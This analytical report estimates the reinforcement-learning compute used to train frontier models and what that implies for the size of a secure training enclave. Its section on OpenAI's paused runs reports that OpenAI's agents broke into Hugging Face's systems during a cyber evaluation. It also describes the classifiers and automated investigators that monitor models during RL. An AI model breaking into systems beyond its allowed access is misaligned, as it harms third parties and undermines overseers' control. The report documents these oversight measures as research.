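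RL's share of pre-training compute depends heavily on whether it is measured in GPU-hours or FLOP. Khatri and colleagues put R1-Zero's RL at 3.75% of V3's pre-training compute, which matches the ratio of GPU-hours (100,000 ÷ 2.66 million). In FLOP, the share is between 0.2% and 0.5% (0.6 to 1.6 × 10^22 ÷ 3.3 × 10^24). GPU-hours are the better measure for an enclave, because an idle chip takes up as much guarded floor space as a busy one. An analyst who starts from FLOP has to guess the utilisation to get GPU-hours, and for RL that guess can easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

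### What the published hours leave out

A published total usually covers little beyond the run that produced the released model. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* explicitly excludes from its hours tests, discarded runs, retries, experimental branches and ablations, which are runs that change or remove one ingredient to measure its effect. Before scaling up, DeepSeek tried its method on a model with 30 billion weights, using older A100 chips, but its cost table counts only H800-hours.

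These experiments can use more compute than the final run. The whole study by Khatri and colleagues took over 400,000 GPU-hours, of which the largest run took 100,000, so the rest of the work used at least three times as many GPU-hours as that run. Testing a single ingredient took up to 16,000 GPU-hours. Some recipes became unstable only after about 4,000 GPU-hours, so a shorter trial would not have exposed the fault. The ratio is probably lower for a typical product, because a company reusing a method it trusts needs fewer experiments than a study of how RL scales. Epoch AI noted in its article on reasoning models that even the more open developers had released no information on research costs.

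Much of this work could stay outside an enclave. DeepSeek's trials on the smaller model tested the method without touching R1's weights, though a thief who watched them could have learned the method. Runs of the full model, including failed ones, have to happen wherever its weights are. Nvidia's supervised training of Llama-Nemotron Ultra broke down after the first pass through the data, and the engineers had to reset the optimiser and resume. An enclave with just enough chips for one clean run would have no spare capacity to recover from such a failure.

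The RL figure usually also excludes supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked examples. For the Indic-language model, this stage took about 17,200 GPU-hours, 23 times as many as RL (17,205 ÷ 763). Whether it belongs in the enclave depends on when the model gains the abilities worth protecting. Nvidia reports that learning to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1 brought Llama-Nemotron Ultra close to R1's level before any RL began. RL then took it past R1. To protect everything from the first useful checkpoint onward, Nvidia would have had to include the supervised stage in the enclave.

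Later rounds of RL may also be missing. After the 140,000 hours of training on reasoning, Nvidia ran a short RL phase on following instructions (fewer than 120 updates) and another on helpfulness (30 updates). Both probably took little compute, but each adds to the time the weights must stay inside the enclave.

A single figure makes even less sense for DeepSeek's newer method. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company trains a separate expert model for each field, such as mathematics, coding and agent tasks, with its own supervised training and RL. It then trains one unified model to match the experts' behaviour on text that the unified model writes itself. The RL phase is therefore a set of runs, which a developer could do one at a time on a few chips or all at once on many. The enclave would also have to hold every expert, because each is a strong model in its own field and the last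 stage needs them all as teachers.

GPU-hours leave out the environment servers, which run on ordinary processors. MiniMax, for example, trained M1 partly on software engineering tasks in sandboxes, and its 512 chips don't include the machines that ran them. Models that score answers do need AI chips. Nvidia used a Llama model with 70 billion weights to check answers against a reference. DeepSeek's reward models, which scored helpfulness and safety, have the same architecture as R1, and its cost table has no separate entry for training them. DeepSeek used these preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 updates in R1's second RL stage, so they may have added little to the total, but a developer that scores answers this way throughout would need many more chips.

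### Why the largest laboratories probably use more

The Chinese companies in the table had far less computing power than the leading American ones. Epoch AI found that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in one year as MiniMax and Zhipu AI, the maker of GLM-5, combined, and that OpenAI's lead was even larger. A company with a small budget has to stop its runs early and look for savings. MiniMax designed M1 so that generating a 100,000-token rollout takes about a quarter of the FLOP that R1 would need. It also developed a new RL algorithm that, in a test on a smaller model, reached the same scores as an established method in half as many updates. Nvidia and Meta, where several of Khatri's colleagues worked, have plenty of chips, but neither run was an all-out attempt at a flagship model. Nvidia started from a model that had already learned to reason from R1's answers, and Khatri's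 run was an experiment on scaling.

Developers can also train a model on the outputs of another model that has already been through RL. Microsoft trained Phi-4-reasoning only on examples written by OpenAI's o3-mini. A variant, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, then had a very brief RL phase of 90 updates. Epoch AI estimated that this phase generated about 460 million tokens and used less than 0.01% of the compute of pre-training. The run is not in the table above because the figure is Epoch AI's and depends on an average rollout length read off a chart. Even if the estimate is several times too low, Phi-4-reasoning-plus shows that a model can score well after very little RL of its own. The company with the most capable model has no stronger model to imitate, so it must do the RL itself.

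The published runs are therefore probably a rough lower bound on what the largest laboratories use for their flagship models. A laboratory with better software might match R1 in fewer GPU-hours, and might run small RL phases for its smaller models. But a company with ten times the budget probably would not stop at R1's level, especially since Khatri and colleagues found that performance kept improving predictably up to 100,000 GPU-hours on a model with only 8 billion weights.

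The age of the runs supports the same conclusion, since all the large ones in the table date from 2025, when RL on this scale was new. In January of that year, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay that Epoch AI quotes that every company was still spending little on RL and that spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million brought huge gains. He added that companies were working to raise their spending to hundreds of millions and billions of dollars. At $2 per GPU-hour, $100 million buys 50 million hours, about 340 times DeepSeek's total for R1 (50 million ÷ 147,000). Using those hours would take 11 years on R1's 512 chips. Finishing in 30 days would take about 69,000 chips (50 million ÷ 30 ÷ 24).

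## What OpenAI's o-series statements imply

OpenAI's o-series models were the first widely used reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI released an early version of o1 in September 2024 and o3 in April 2025. It has not published how many chips, hours or FLOP either model's RL phase took, but it has published two charts and a statement about how much the compute grew from one model to the next. These give a rough estimate when combined with other companies' published runs.

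### The two charts

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the post that introduced o1, plots the model's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition that DeepSeek also used to test R1. One plot shows accuracy against the compute used in training, and the other against the compute used in answering. Accuracy rises steadily in both. The compute axes are logarithmic and have no units, so a reader can tell that one version of o1 had ten times the compute of another, but not how many chips either version used.

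When OpenAI (2025) launched o3 on 16 April 2025, it wrote that it had "pushed an additional order of magnitude in both training compute and inference-time reasoning". A chart in the launch livestream plotted o1 and o3 on the same axis, with the final o3 at ten times the compute of o1. The earliest version of o1 on the chart had about a ten-thousandth of o3's compute and scored around 25%. According to Epoch AI, the presenters said nothing beyond what the chart showed.

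### Why the axis probably shows RL compute

"Training compute" on the o3 chart could mean compute for all of training or only for the RL phase. If it meant all of training, the chart would reveal little about RL. In May 2025 Epoch AI gave two reasons for thinking that it meant RL alone. First, a model trained with a ten-thousandth of o3's total compute would be hopeless at AIME, which was hard for even the best models until late 2024. Second, if the chart showed total compute, OpenAI must have trained many versions of o1 from barely pre-trained models, which would be strange.

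A comparison with GPT-4o, the likely base model for o1, supports the first reason. Epoch AI estimates from benchmark scores that training GPT-4o took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and GPT-4o solved only about a tenth of the AIME problems in OpenAI's tests. If the axis showed total compute and o3 took 10^26 FLOP, the first version of o1 would have taken 10^22 FLOP, less than a three-thousandth of GPT-4o's compute, and scored more than twice as well as GPT-4o.

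OpenAI's wording also suggests that "train-time compute" means RL compute. The o1 post says that performance improves with more reinforcement learning ("train-time compute"), treating the two as the same. The o3 statement appears under a heading about continuing to scale RL, and The Decoder reports that OpenAI's Nat McAleese talked about the increased scale of RL when explaining o3's train-time compute. The inference is therefore fairly strong, but not certain, because the chart is unlabelled.

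The unit is less certain because, as Epoch AI points out, nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company measures training compute for these models. A tenfold rise in FLOP is a tenfold rise in GPU-hours only if utilisation stayed the same, and R1-Zero's run showed how low utilisation in RL can be. The estimates below assume constant utilisation.

### Finding an anchor

Converting the ratio into an amount of compute requires an absolute figure for either o1 or o3. As a stand-in, Epoch AI used Erdil's estimate for DeepSeek-R1, whose benchmark scores were close to o1's. That estimate, 6 × 10^23 FLOP, was the best available in May 2025.

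Similar scores are weak evidence of similar compute, as Epoch AI recognised. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra scored about as well as o1 and R1 after 140,000 H100-hours of RL. Epoch AI converted this to about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP by assuming 30% utilisation, but warned that utilisation in RL might differ. The result is a quarter of Epoch AI's estimate for R1 and under 1% of the compute used to train the Llama model that Nvidia started from. But Nvidia had first trained its model on R1's answers, a shortcut that OpenAI did not have when it made o1.

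A competitor's assessment gives the R1 comparison some support. Amodei wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025) that R1 essentially replicated o1 and that the two appeared to be at similar scale. He was judging both from outside, though he could presumably compare them with Anthropic's own RL runs.

o1 may also be a larger model than R1, which would make every token more expensive to generate and to train on. Epoch AI thought this likely because o1 cost more to run. OpenAI charged $60 per million tokens of o1's output, while DeepSeek charged $2.20 for R1's. However, Erdil had put most of that gap down to OpenAI's profit margin, so the price is poor evidence of size. OpenAI's training could have been more efficient than DeepSeek's, since it had reportedly worked on reasoning models since 2023, or less efficient, since it had more chips and less need to save them.

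### Amodei's upper bound

Amodei's essay also helps to set an upper bound on the estimate. He wrote it after OpenAI had announced o3 but before its release, and said that every company's spending on RL was small compared with the "hundreds of millions" of dollars they were working towards. Epoch AI took this to mean that no RL run had yet cost that much. DeepSeek-V3's pre-training took 3 × 10^24 FLOP and cost about $6 million, so hundreds of millions of dollars would buy roughly 100 times as much compute, or over 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI concluded that the RL phase of o1, and most likely of o3, was smaller than the largest training runs of the time.

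That conversion assumes that a dollar buys as much computation in RL as in pre-training, but DeepSeek got far less per dollar in RL. At R1-Zero's rate, the 50 million GPU-hours that $100 million buys would yield only 3 to 8 × 10^24 FLOP (50 million × 0.6 to 1.6 × 10^22 ÷ 101,000). The limit is therefore better stated in GPU-hours. It is also loose, because Amodei could only guess at OpenAI's spending and OpenAI may have trained the final o3 after he wrote.

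His more specific comparison, between spending $0.1 million and $1 million, might describe real runs, but Epoch AI could not tell whether he had particular models in mind or was only giving an example. At $2 per GPU-hour, the two sums would buy 50,000 and 500,000 GPU-hours.

### A range for o1 and o3

The table sets o1's RL phase equal to each anchor in turn and multiplies by ten to get o3's. All the figures for the two OpenAI models are calculated from these assumptions.

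| Anchor | o1, FLOP | o1, GPU-hours | o3, FLOP | o3, GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, Erdil's estimate (early 2025) | 6 × 10^23 | 500,000 | 6 × 10^24 | 5 million |
| R1-Zero, DeepSeek's later figures | 0.6 to 1.6 × 10^22 | 101,000 | 0.6 to 1.6 × 10^23 | 1 million |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra, at 30% utilisation | 1.5 × 10^23 | 140,000 | 1.5 × 10^24 | 1.4 million |

Replacing Erdil's estimate with DeepSeek's own figures cuts the FLOP for o3 by a factor of 40 to 100, but cuts the GPU-hours by only a factor of five. Including R1's second RL run would raise the figures in the middle row by about 40%. If o1 had three times as many active weights as R1 and everything else were equal, the FLOP and GPU-hours in the first two rows would triple.

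A few million GPU-hours is a reasonable guess for o3. The two anchors with published hours give 1 to 1.4 million, but OpenAI had no model to imitate and o1 may have been larger, which suggests that the true figure is higher. It could still fall outside the table's range, since all three rows are based on the assumption that another company's run resembled o1's.

In an article on the value of reasoning training, Epoch AI separately estimated that the extra compute for models from o1-preview to o3 was most likely under 20% of their base model's. If the base was GPT-4o, the limit is 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP (20% of 3.8 × 10^25), slightly above the highest figure for o3 in the table. This agreement is weak evidence, because the article gives no derivation for the 20%, which may come from the same estimate of R1.

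If o3's RL phase took 1 million GPU-hours, finishing it in 30 days would require about 1,400 chips. If it took 5 million, it would require about 6,900. At the 10.2-kilowatt rating of an eight-chip H100 server, these would draw about 1.8 and 8.8 megawatts before cooling. An enclave for 6,900 chips would be a substantial building with its own power supply, but much smaller than the 100,000-chip sites developers build for pre-training.

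Estimates in the same article suggest how much a developer would protect with those chips. Epoch AI estimated that, without reasoning, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much pre-training to match o1 on a test of graduate-level science questions. Its estimates for other models and tests centre on about ten times but vary widely. Some of the gain comes from letting the model think for longer, which a thief could also do. In Anthropic's models, where Epoch AI could separate the two, reasoning training and longer thinking contributed about equally.

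### Why tenfold growth cannot last

If o3's RL phase was small compared with pre-training, OpenAI could multiply it by ten without much effect on total training compute. For example, if RL used 1% as much compute as pre-training, a tenfold increase in RL would raise the total by only 9%. If RL started at 10%, the same increase would nearly double the total, from 1.1 to 2 times the pre-training compute. If it started at 100%, the total would grow 5.5-fold, from 2 to 11 times the pre-training compute, and the developer would need a much larger data centre.

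Epoch AI built a forecast on this in May 2025. OpenAI had released o3 four months after the full version of o1, so RL compute seemed to be growing tenfold every three to five months. Total compute in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. RL compute is part of that total, so it could grow faster only until it made up a large share, and would then have to slow to the overall rate. Epoch AI thought this slowdown might come within a year if RL compute was less than a factor of 1,000 below that of the largest runs.

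The date RL compute catches up with the largest training runs depends on the size of o3's run. If RL compute grows tenfold every four months, it gains 0.25 orders of magnitude a month. The largest runs gain 0.05, so the gap closes by 0.2 a month. Epoch AI put the largest runs at over 10^26 FLOP. Starting from 6 × 10^24 FLOP in April 2025, RL would catch up in about six months. Starting from the lower figures based on DeepSeek's disclosure, it would take 14 to 16 months, until the summer of 2026. The range is narrower in GPU-hours. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation, and RL would catch up in six months from 5 million hours or nine months from 1 million.

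Because the assumed growth is so fast, even a hundredfold error in the starting point changes the date when RL catches up by only ten months. The growth rate matters more, and the evidence for it is a single tenfold increase between two models released four months apart. OpenAI has not said when it trained them. If the increase took eight months, RL starting from 1 million GPU-hours would need about two years to catch up instead of nine months.

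The forecast also assumes that developers want RL to grow that large. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, Dylan Patel and AJ Kourabi wrote in June 2025 that labs still spent little on RL compared with pre-training. They asked what stops RL compute from matching or exceeding pre-training compute, and reproduced a slide by Dan Roberts of OpenAI with a caption describing it as where the labs want to go.

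RL needs varied, difficult problems with answers that software can check, and Epoch AI was unsure whether developers could find, write or generate enough of them. It was also unsure how well training on mathematics and code would carry over to tasks where success is harder to define. If either proves a serious obstacle, RL compute might stop growing well before it matches pre-training compute, and the enclave could stay small.

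Research could also slow growth, because experiments use chips that could otherwise go into a larger run. Epoch AI found that only 9.6% of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on research and development (R&D) compute in 2024 went to final training runs. OpenAI therefore spent about $9.40 on other R&D compute for every dollar it spent on those runs (90.4 ÷ 9.6). This ratio covers all kinds of research and could be quite different for RL alone.

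Once RL compute grows at the overall rate, it will still quadruple each year. An enclave just large enough for one year's run would have a quarter of the computing power needed for the next year's, unless the developer accepted a longer run or replaced the chips with faster ones.

### GPT-5 and after

When it launched o3, OpenAI said it was bringing the o-series and the GPT series together. GPT-5 followed in August 2025. OpenAI does not appear to have published an RL compute chart comparable to its o3 chart for GPT-5 or any later model. Its comparisons of GPT-5 with o3 vary the length of the models' reasoning at inference and don't show how long either model was trained.

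Outside analysts have had to rely on what they know about the model as a whole. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5 very likely took less compute than GPT-4.5, a large model OpenAI released earlier that year. Each previous generation had used about 100 times as much compute as the one before. On that trend, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP of pre-training.

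Epoch AI attributes this to extra RL having become a better use of compute than extra pre-training. Until about September 2024, most language models took around 100 times as much pre-training as post-training, which is everything after pre-training, including RL. With the new reasoning methods, a developer could cut pre-training roughly tenfold and get the same performance. In Epoch AI's example, $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training with the new methods might match a model that cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. The tenfold saving is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies between benchmarks.

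Epoch AI thinks OpenAI did not apply the new methods to GPT-4.5 because it lacked the time, data and compute for experiments. A larger model takes longer to run through its training environments, and each test of a new recipe takes longer too. OpenAI was also under pressure from Anthropic, whose models were better at coding. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believed that OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than an Anthropic model and regarded its coding as "a big disaster".

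The comparison with GPT-4.5 puts a loose upper limit on the compute used in GPT-5's RL phase. Epoch AI lists GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, a low-precision estimate. If GPT-5 used GPT-4o as its base, as SemiAnalysis reports, and took no more compute in total than GPT-4.5, then everything after pre-training took less than 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP (6.4 minus 3.8 for GPT-4o). That is 18 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation, but over 160 million at the rate R1-Zero achieved. OpenAI's software is presumably much better than DeepSeek's was in early 2025, but the limit could still be tens of millions of H100-hours.

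It also provides a check on the estimates for o3. Another tenfold increase in the four months to August 2025 would raise the highest estimate to 6 × 10^25 FLOP. Adding GPT-4o's pre-training brings the total to about 10^26, well above Epoch AI's figure of 6.4 × 10^25 for GPT-4.5. Starting from DeepSeek's disclosed figures, the same increase gives only 0.6 to 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP for RL, which keeps the total well below the GPT-4.5 figure. Either o3's RL phase was smaller than the highest estimate, RL grew more slowly after o3, or GPT-4.5 was larger than Epoch's figure. The last is quite possible, since the same list elsewhere describes GPT-4.5 as comparable in scale to xAI's Grok-3, which it puts at 4.6 × 10^26.

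Epoch AI expected the shift away from larger models to be temporary. In September 2025 it estimated that post-training compute was still growing about tenfold every four months, limited by how quickly developers could build environments, and thought this could not continue for much more than a year. It expected GPT-6 to take more compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5, as OpenAI brought new data centres into use. SemiAnalysis has since reported that OpenAI fixed problems with its pre-training, which would let it scale pre-training and post-training at the same time. That combination would require the most compute from an enclave, because each rollout takes more compute on a larger model and the developer would also generate more of them.

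## Grok 4 and frontier reinforcement learning since

In July 2025, three months after OpenAI released o3, Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4. xAI said more about Grok 4's RL than OpenAI had about o3's, and it named the cluster it used, Colossus, a site in Memphis with 200,000 GPUs. Grok 4 is therefore the best available starting point for estimating a large American developer's RL phase, although xAI did not report the hours used and its statements are not all consistent.

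### What xAI said

xAI's launch announcement, *Grok 4* (2025), says the company used Colossus, its 200,000-chip cluster, to run RL "at pretraining scale". It says new infrastructure and algorithms made training six times as compute-efficient, and describes a large effort to collect tasks with checkable answers in fields beyond mathematics and code. It also reports that performance rose smoothly as xAI trained on "over an order of magnitude more compute than had been used previously". The announcement does not say whether the run used the whole cluster, or for how long.

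xAI gave more comparisons at the launch. According to The Information, the company said it had spent ten times as much compute on RL for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. R&D World, a trade magazine, reports a different comparison by xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, who said that Grok 4 had ten times the RL compute of any rival model. xAI could measure the increase over Grok 3, but it could only guess at OpenAI's or Anthropic's compute. The opening slide of the livestream seemed to show that Grok 4 had as much pre-training as Grok 3, and an equal amount of RL on top.

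Musk also said that Grok 4 had 100 times more training than Grok 2, with a tenfold increase at each generation. If the slide is right, he can't have meant total compute. If pre-training took 1 unit for both Grok 3 and Grok 4, and RL rose from 0.1 to 1, the total rose from 1.1 to 2 units, or about 1.8-fold. Musk seems to have multiplied a tenfold rise in pre-training, from Grok 2 to Grok 3, by a tenfold rise in RL, from Grok 3 to Grok 4. His figure therefore can't be used to work out how many chips the run needed.

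The sixfold gain in efficiency is also ambiguous. If xAI counted it as part of the tenfold increase in RL compute, chip time rose to only about 1.7 times Grok 3's (10 ÷ 6). If the gain was additional, the run did as much useful work as the old methods would have done with 60 times Grok 3's RL compute. The announcement's wording fits the second reading better, because xAI describes training on more compute and lists efficiency separately.

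### Epoch AI's estimate for all of Grok 4's training

Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours in total, based on what was known about Grok 3's training and assumptions about how much xAI had scaled up. Colossus's 200,000 chips would take about 51 days to do that much work (246 million ÷ 200,000 ÷ 24).

Epoch AI then used the hours to estimate electricity use. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. Epoch AI multiplied this by 2.03 to include other hardware such as network switches, by 1.2 for cooling and power supply losses, and by about 0.75 because chips rarely draw their maximum during training. The result is 1.28 kilowatts per chip. Over 246 million hours, that comes to about 315 gigawatt-hours, close to the 310 that Epoch AI published.

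Epoch AI estimates that the run cost $490 million. It reached this figure first with a rental price of $1.90 to $2.20 per H100-hour, and again by adding the cost of electricity to the value the chips lost during the run. Both methods use the same number of H100-hours, so their agreement supports the price per hour but not the number of hours.

Epoch AI warns that its figures for FLOP and GPU-hours are significantly uncertain and that xAI's public statements "are often vague". It gives ranges for chip and electricity prices, but a single figure for GPU-hours.

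Some outside analysts suppose that xAI pre-trained Grok 3 on 100,000 H100s for about three months, which is 216 million H100-hours (100,000 × 90 × 24). If Grok 4 had the same pre-training, Epoch AI's total leaves only 30 million H100-hours for RL. If RL instead used as many H100-hours as pre-training, the total was 432 million, well above Epoch AI's figure. An even split between pre-training and RL fits Epoch AI's total only if pre-training took about 123 million H100-hours, or 51 days on 100,000 H100s.

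### Equal FLOP or equal GPU-hours

"Pretraining scale" could mean that RL did as much arithmetic as pre-training or that it used as many GPU-hours. The two differ because RL uses chips less efficiently. When Epoch AI estimates the cost of other companies' models, it assumes a utilisation of 15% to 35% for pre-training and 5% to 20% for RL. If Grok 4's pre-training ran at 30% and its RL at 6%, RL would have done a fifth as many FLOP as pre-training in the same number of GPU-hours, or needed five times as many GPU-hours to do the same number of FLOP.

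Soon after the launch, some analysts took the slide literally, while others argued that RL used only about a fifth as much compute as pre-training (roughly 6 × 10^25 FLOP against 3 × 10^26). Both views can be right if the slide compared GPU-hours and the second group counted FLOP.

xAI's prices for Grok 4 offer some support for a fivefold difference in utilisation between pre-training and generating rollouts. xAI charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Processing input is much like pre-training, and producing output is the same work as generating rollouts. If prices are proportional to chip time per token, generation is about five times less efficient. But prices also depend on what customers will pay, and some analysts have since put the difference at three to four times.

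The table applies each reading to Epoch AI's total of 246 million H100-hours. All of its figures are arithmetic.

| Reading | RL's share of GPU-hours | RL, H100-hours | Days on 200,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal FLOP, with RL at a fifth of the utilisation | 83% | 205 million | 43 |
| Equal GPU-hours | 50% | 123 million | 26 |
| RL takes a fifth of the GPU-hours | 20% | 49 million | 10 |

xAI would have found it hard to spend as many FLOP on RL as on pretraining between the releases of Grok 3 and Grok 4. Epoch AI puts Grok 4's training at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so an equal share for RL would be 2.5 × 10^26. At 10% utilisation, that takes about 690 million H100-hours (2.5 × 10^26 ÷ (10^14 × 3,600)). xAI released Grok 3 on 17 February 2025 and Grok 4 on 9 July, 142 days later. Running RL on all 200,000 chips for that whole period would have supplied only about 680 million hours (200,000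 × 142 × 24). The time available was shorter in practice, because Colossus was still growing in February and xAI needed time to test the model. Equal FLOP would therefore have required much better utilisation or a start well before Grok 3's release. Spending as many GPU-hours on RL as on pretraining would have taken less than a month.

The FLOP figure is a poor basis for estimating RL. Dividing it by 246 million H100-hours gives an average of 5.6 × 10^14 FLOP a second per chip, or 57% of the H100's 16-bit peak. Epoch AI elsewhere assumes only 15% to 35% for pre-training, and RL would have lowered the average. Both figures could be right if xAI did much of the work in 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast on an H100. Otherwise, either the FLOP figure is too high or the number of hours is too low.

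Ba's comparison with rivals suggests a lower figure than assuming equal GPU-hours does. If o3's RL phase took 1 to 5 million GPU-hours, as estimated in the previous section, ten times that is 10 to 50 million. For 123 million to be ten times the largest rival run, a competitor must have used about 12 million by July 2025. That is possible, but Ba's remark deserves little weight because it was a promotional claim at a product launch about figures other companies had not disclosed.

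Grok 4's RL phase plausibly used about 50 to 125 million H100-hours. The total could be over 200 million if Grok 3's pre-training took three months and RL used as much compute. Even the low end, 49 million, is about ten times the highest estimate for o3 and 190 times the 258,000 hours that MiniMax reported for M1.

Grok 4 may have been unusual for its time. Epoch AI noted in September 2025 that most of the best models released since GPT-4, including o3, had used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. xAI also had a very large cluster that it could devote to a single run. *xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) describes Colossus as the largest fully operational single cluster in September 2025, excluding Google, which trains across several sites. Colossus then held about 200,000 H100s and H200s, plus 30,000 newer GB200s.

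### What developers have disclosed in 2026

Since Grok 4, developers have built much larger clusters but have said little about RL. No public figures appear to exist for the RL compute, cluster size or run length of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's 2026 Claude models, Google's Gemini 4, Meta's Muse Spark, or xAI's Grok 4.5 and its successors. In July 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, probably only because developers had stopped disclosing enough to estimate their runs. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year. At that rate, the largest run a year after Grok 4 would have taken some 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP.

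OpenAI has disclosed the most about Astra, which it released in September 2026. It said that Astra came from its largest training run yet, on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, said that the company used those GPUs for pre-training, according to *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战* (2026) by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai (第一财经). The figure therefore doesn't give the size of the RL run. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits years of research and large investments in pre-training, RL and alignment, but doesn't break down the compute between them.

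Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, identified the chips as Grace Blackwells, the family that includes the GB200, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) adds that training lasted 90 to 120 days and cost $500 million to $1 billion. The article gives no source for the duration. The cost doesn't independently confirm it, because the cost is 100,000 GPUs multiplied by the duration and an hourly price of $2.50 to $3.50 per GPU.

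If the duration is right, the run took 216 to 288 million GPU-hours. A GB200 chip does about 2.5 times as much arithmetic per second as an H100 and has a similar advantage in memory speed, so this equals roughly 540 to 720 million H100-hours. If Clark's account is accurate, most or all of the run was presumably pre-training.

Axios also reports that Astra is the first OpenAI model for which other models played a significant role in supervising training. The supervising models may have scored rollouts, monitored for misbehaviour, or both. Either task requires chips in addition to those that generate the rollouts and train Astra.

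Evidence about Anthropic is less direct. Epoch AI estimates the total training compute for Claude Opus 4 (2025) at 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, but labels the figure speculative and derives it largely by comparison with other models. Barber and Denain, in a newsletter article for Epoch AI, cite a report by The Information that in September 2025 Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on RL environments in the following year. If Anthropic spends that much on environments, it presumably also plans to spend a lot on running them, but the report describes only a discussion and gives no compute figure.

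Cursor, which makes a programming tool, has reportedly gone furthest in shifting compute towards RL. According to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), Cursor disclosed that Composer 1.5, a model used in its product, took more compute for RL than for pre-training the base model. Digital Applied, a vendor writing on its own blog, also claims that the same is now true at frontier labs generally, but Cursor's ratio doesn't establish that. A specialised coding model can have a small base model, so its RL run can use more compute than pre-training did without being large.

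Analysts disagree about how quickly RL compute must have grown to produce the latest models. SemiAnalysis wrote in January 2026 that increases in RL compute had driven the major capability gains of the preceding months and that labs were "laser focused" on further increases. Epoch AI later called the data on RL scaling "thin" and thought RL had probably become much more compute-efficient since o1 and o3. If so, a model far better than o3 may not have required proportionally more GPU-hours.

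### OpenAI's paused runs

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It did so because its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber-security evaluation in July, and because it had found early evidence that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. Its "largest planned frontier RL run" remained on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs.

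OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) says the company had held back certain larger RL runs for future versions of Astra. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August but continued to hold back some smaller experimental ones. The August statement calls the large run "planned", while *Path to Astra* describes it as paused and restarted, so it is unclear how much of the run OpenAI had completed before the hold.

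Neither statement gives the run's chips, GPU-hours or expected length, and none of these can be inferred from the length of the pause. But the statements show that OpenAI treats a large RL run as a separate job that it can schedule, stop and restart without halting all its other training. That would help a developer with an enclave, because a run could stop for an inspection or a repair and continue later from a checkpoint.

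RL continues after a model is ready for release. OpenAI restarted the large run six days before it released Astra, to train later versions. An enclave for RL would therefore probably be in use most of the time, because each version's run would follow the last and smaller experiments would need the same chips.

OpenAI's new safeguards increase the compute a run needs. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token it generates and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and tool use. OpenAI requires this for all RL with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute it covers, though the figure varies widely between workloads. If generation takes 57% to 80% of a run's GPU-hours, as in the earlier examples, monitoring adds 11%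 to 16% to the whole run. The classifiers need data from inside the model as it runs, so they would have to be in the enclave with the generators.

The isolation OpenAI describes is mainly meant to stop the model from reaching other systems. Stopping a state from stealing the weights is a different problem, but both require a developer to move its RL runs into a more restrictive environment. OpenAI reported that the move had taken substantial engineering work and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Weeks after the July incident, a significant number of Astra workloads were still paused until OpenAI could migrate them.

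### Low, middle and high estimates

The estimates below cover the RL phase of one flagship model at a leading American developer in October 2026. They exclude failed runs, smaller experiments, environment servers and monitoring. An hour on a GB200 counts as 2.5 H100-hours.

| Estimate | H100-hours | Starting point | Cost at $2 per hour | Days on 200,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 million | Twice the highest estimate for o3 | $20 million | 2 |
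| Middle | 100 million | Grok 4, with RL at 20% to 50% of GPU-hours | $200 million | 21 |
| High | 600 million | As many GPU-hours as reported for Astra's training | $1.2 billion | 125 |

The low estimate would be right if better algorithms had accounted for most of the growth since o3, or if developers had run short of good tasks. It would also fit a developer that does most of its RL on a small model. It looks too low for a flagship model. A company that spent $1 billion on environments would have spent 50 times as much on tasks as on the compute for this run, although it could use the same tasks in many runs.

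The middle estimate assumes that other leading developers now use about as much compute for RL as xAI did in 2025. The cost is in line with the "hundreds of millions" of dollars that Amodei said companies were working towards. OpenAI could also afford it. Epoch AI cites projections that OpenAI's R&D compute spending would reach about $9 billion in 2025. If 9.6% of that went to final training runs, as in 2024, those runs used about 430 million H100-hours in total at $2 per hour (9.6% × $9 billion ÷ $2), and this RL phase would take less than a quarter of that. The estimate is more likely to be too low than too high, because Grok 4 is 15 months old and developers have much larger clusters now.

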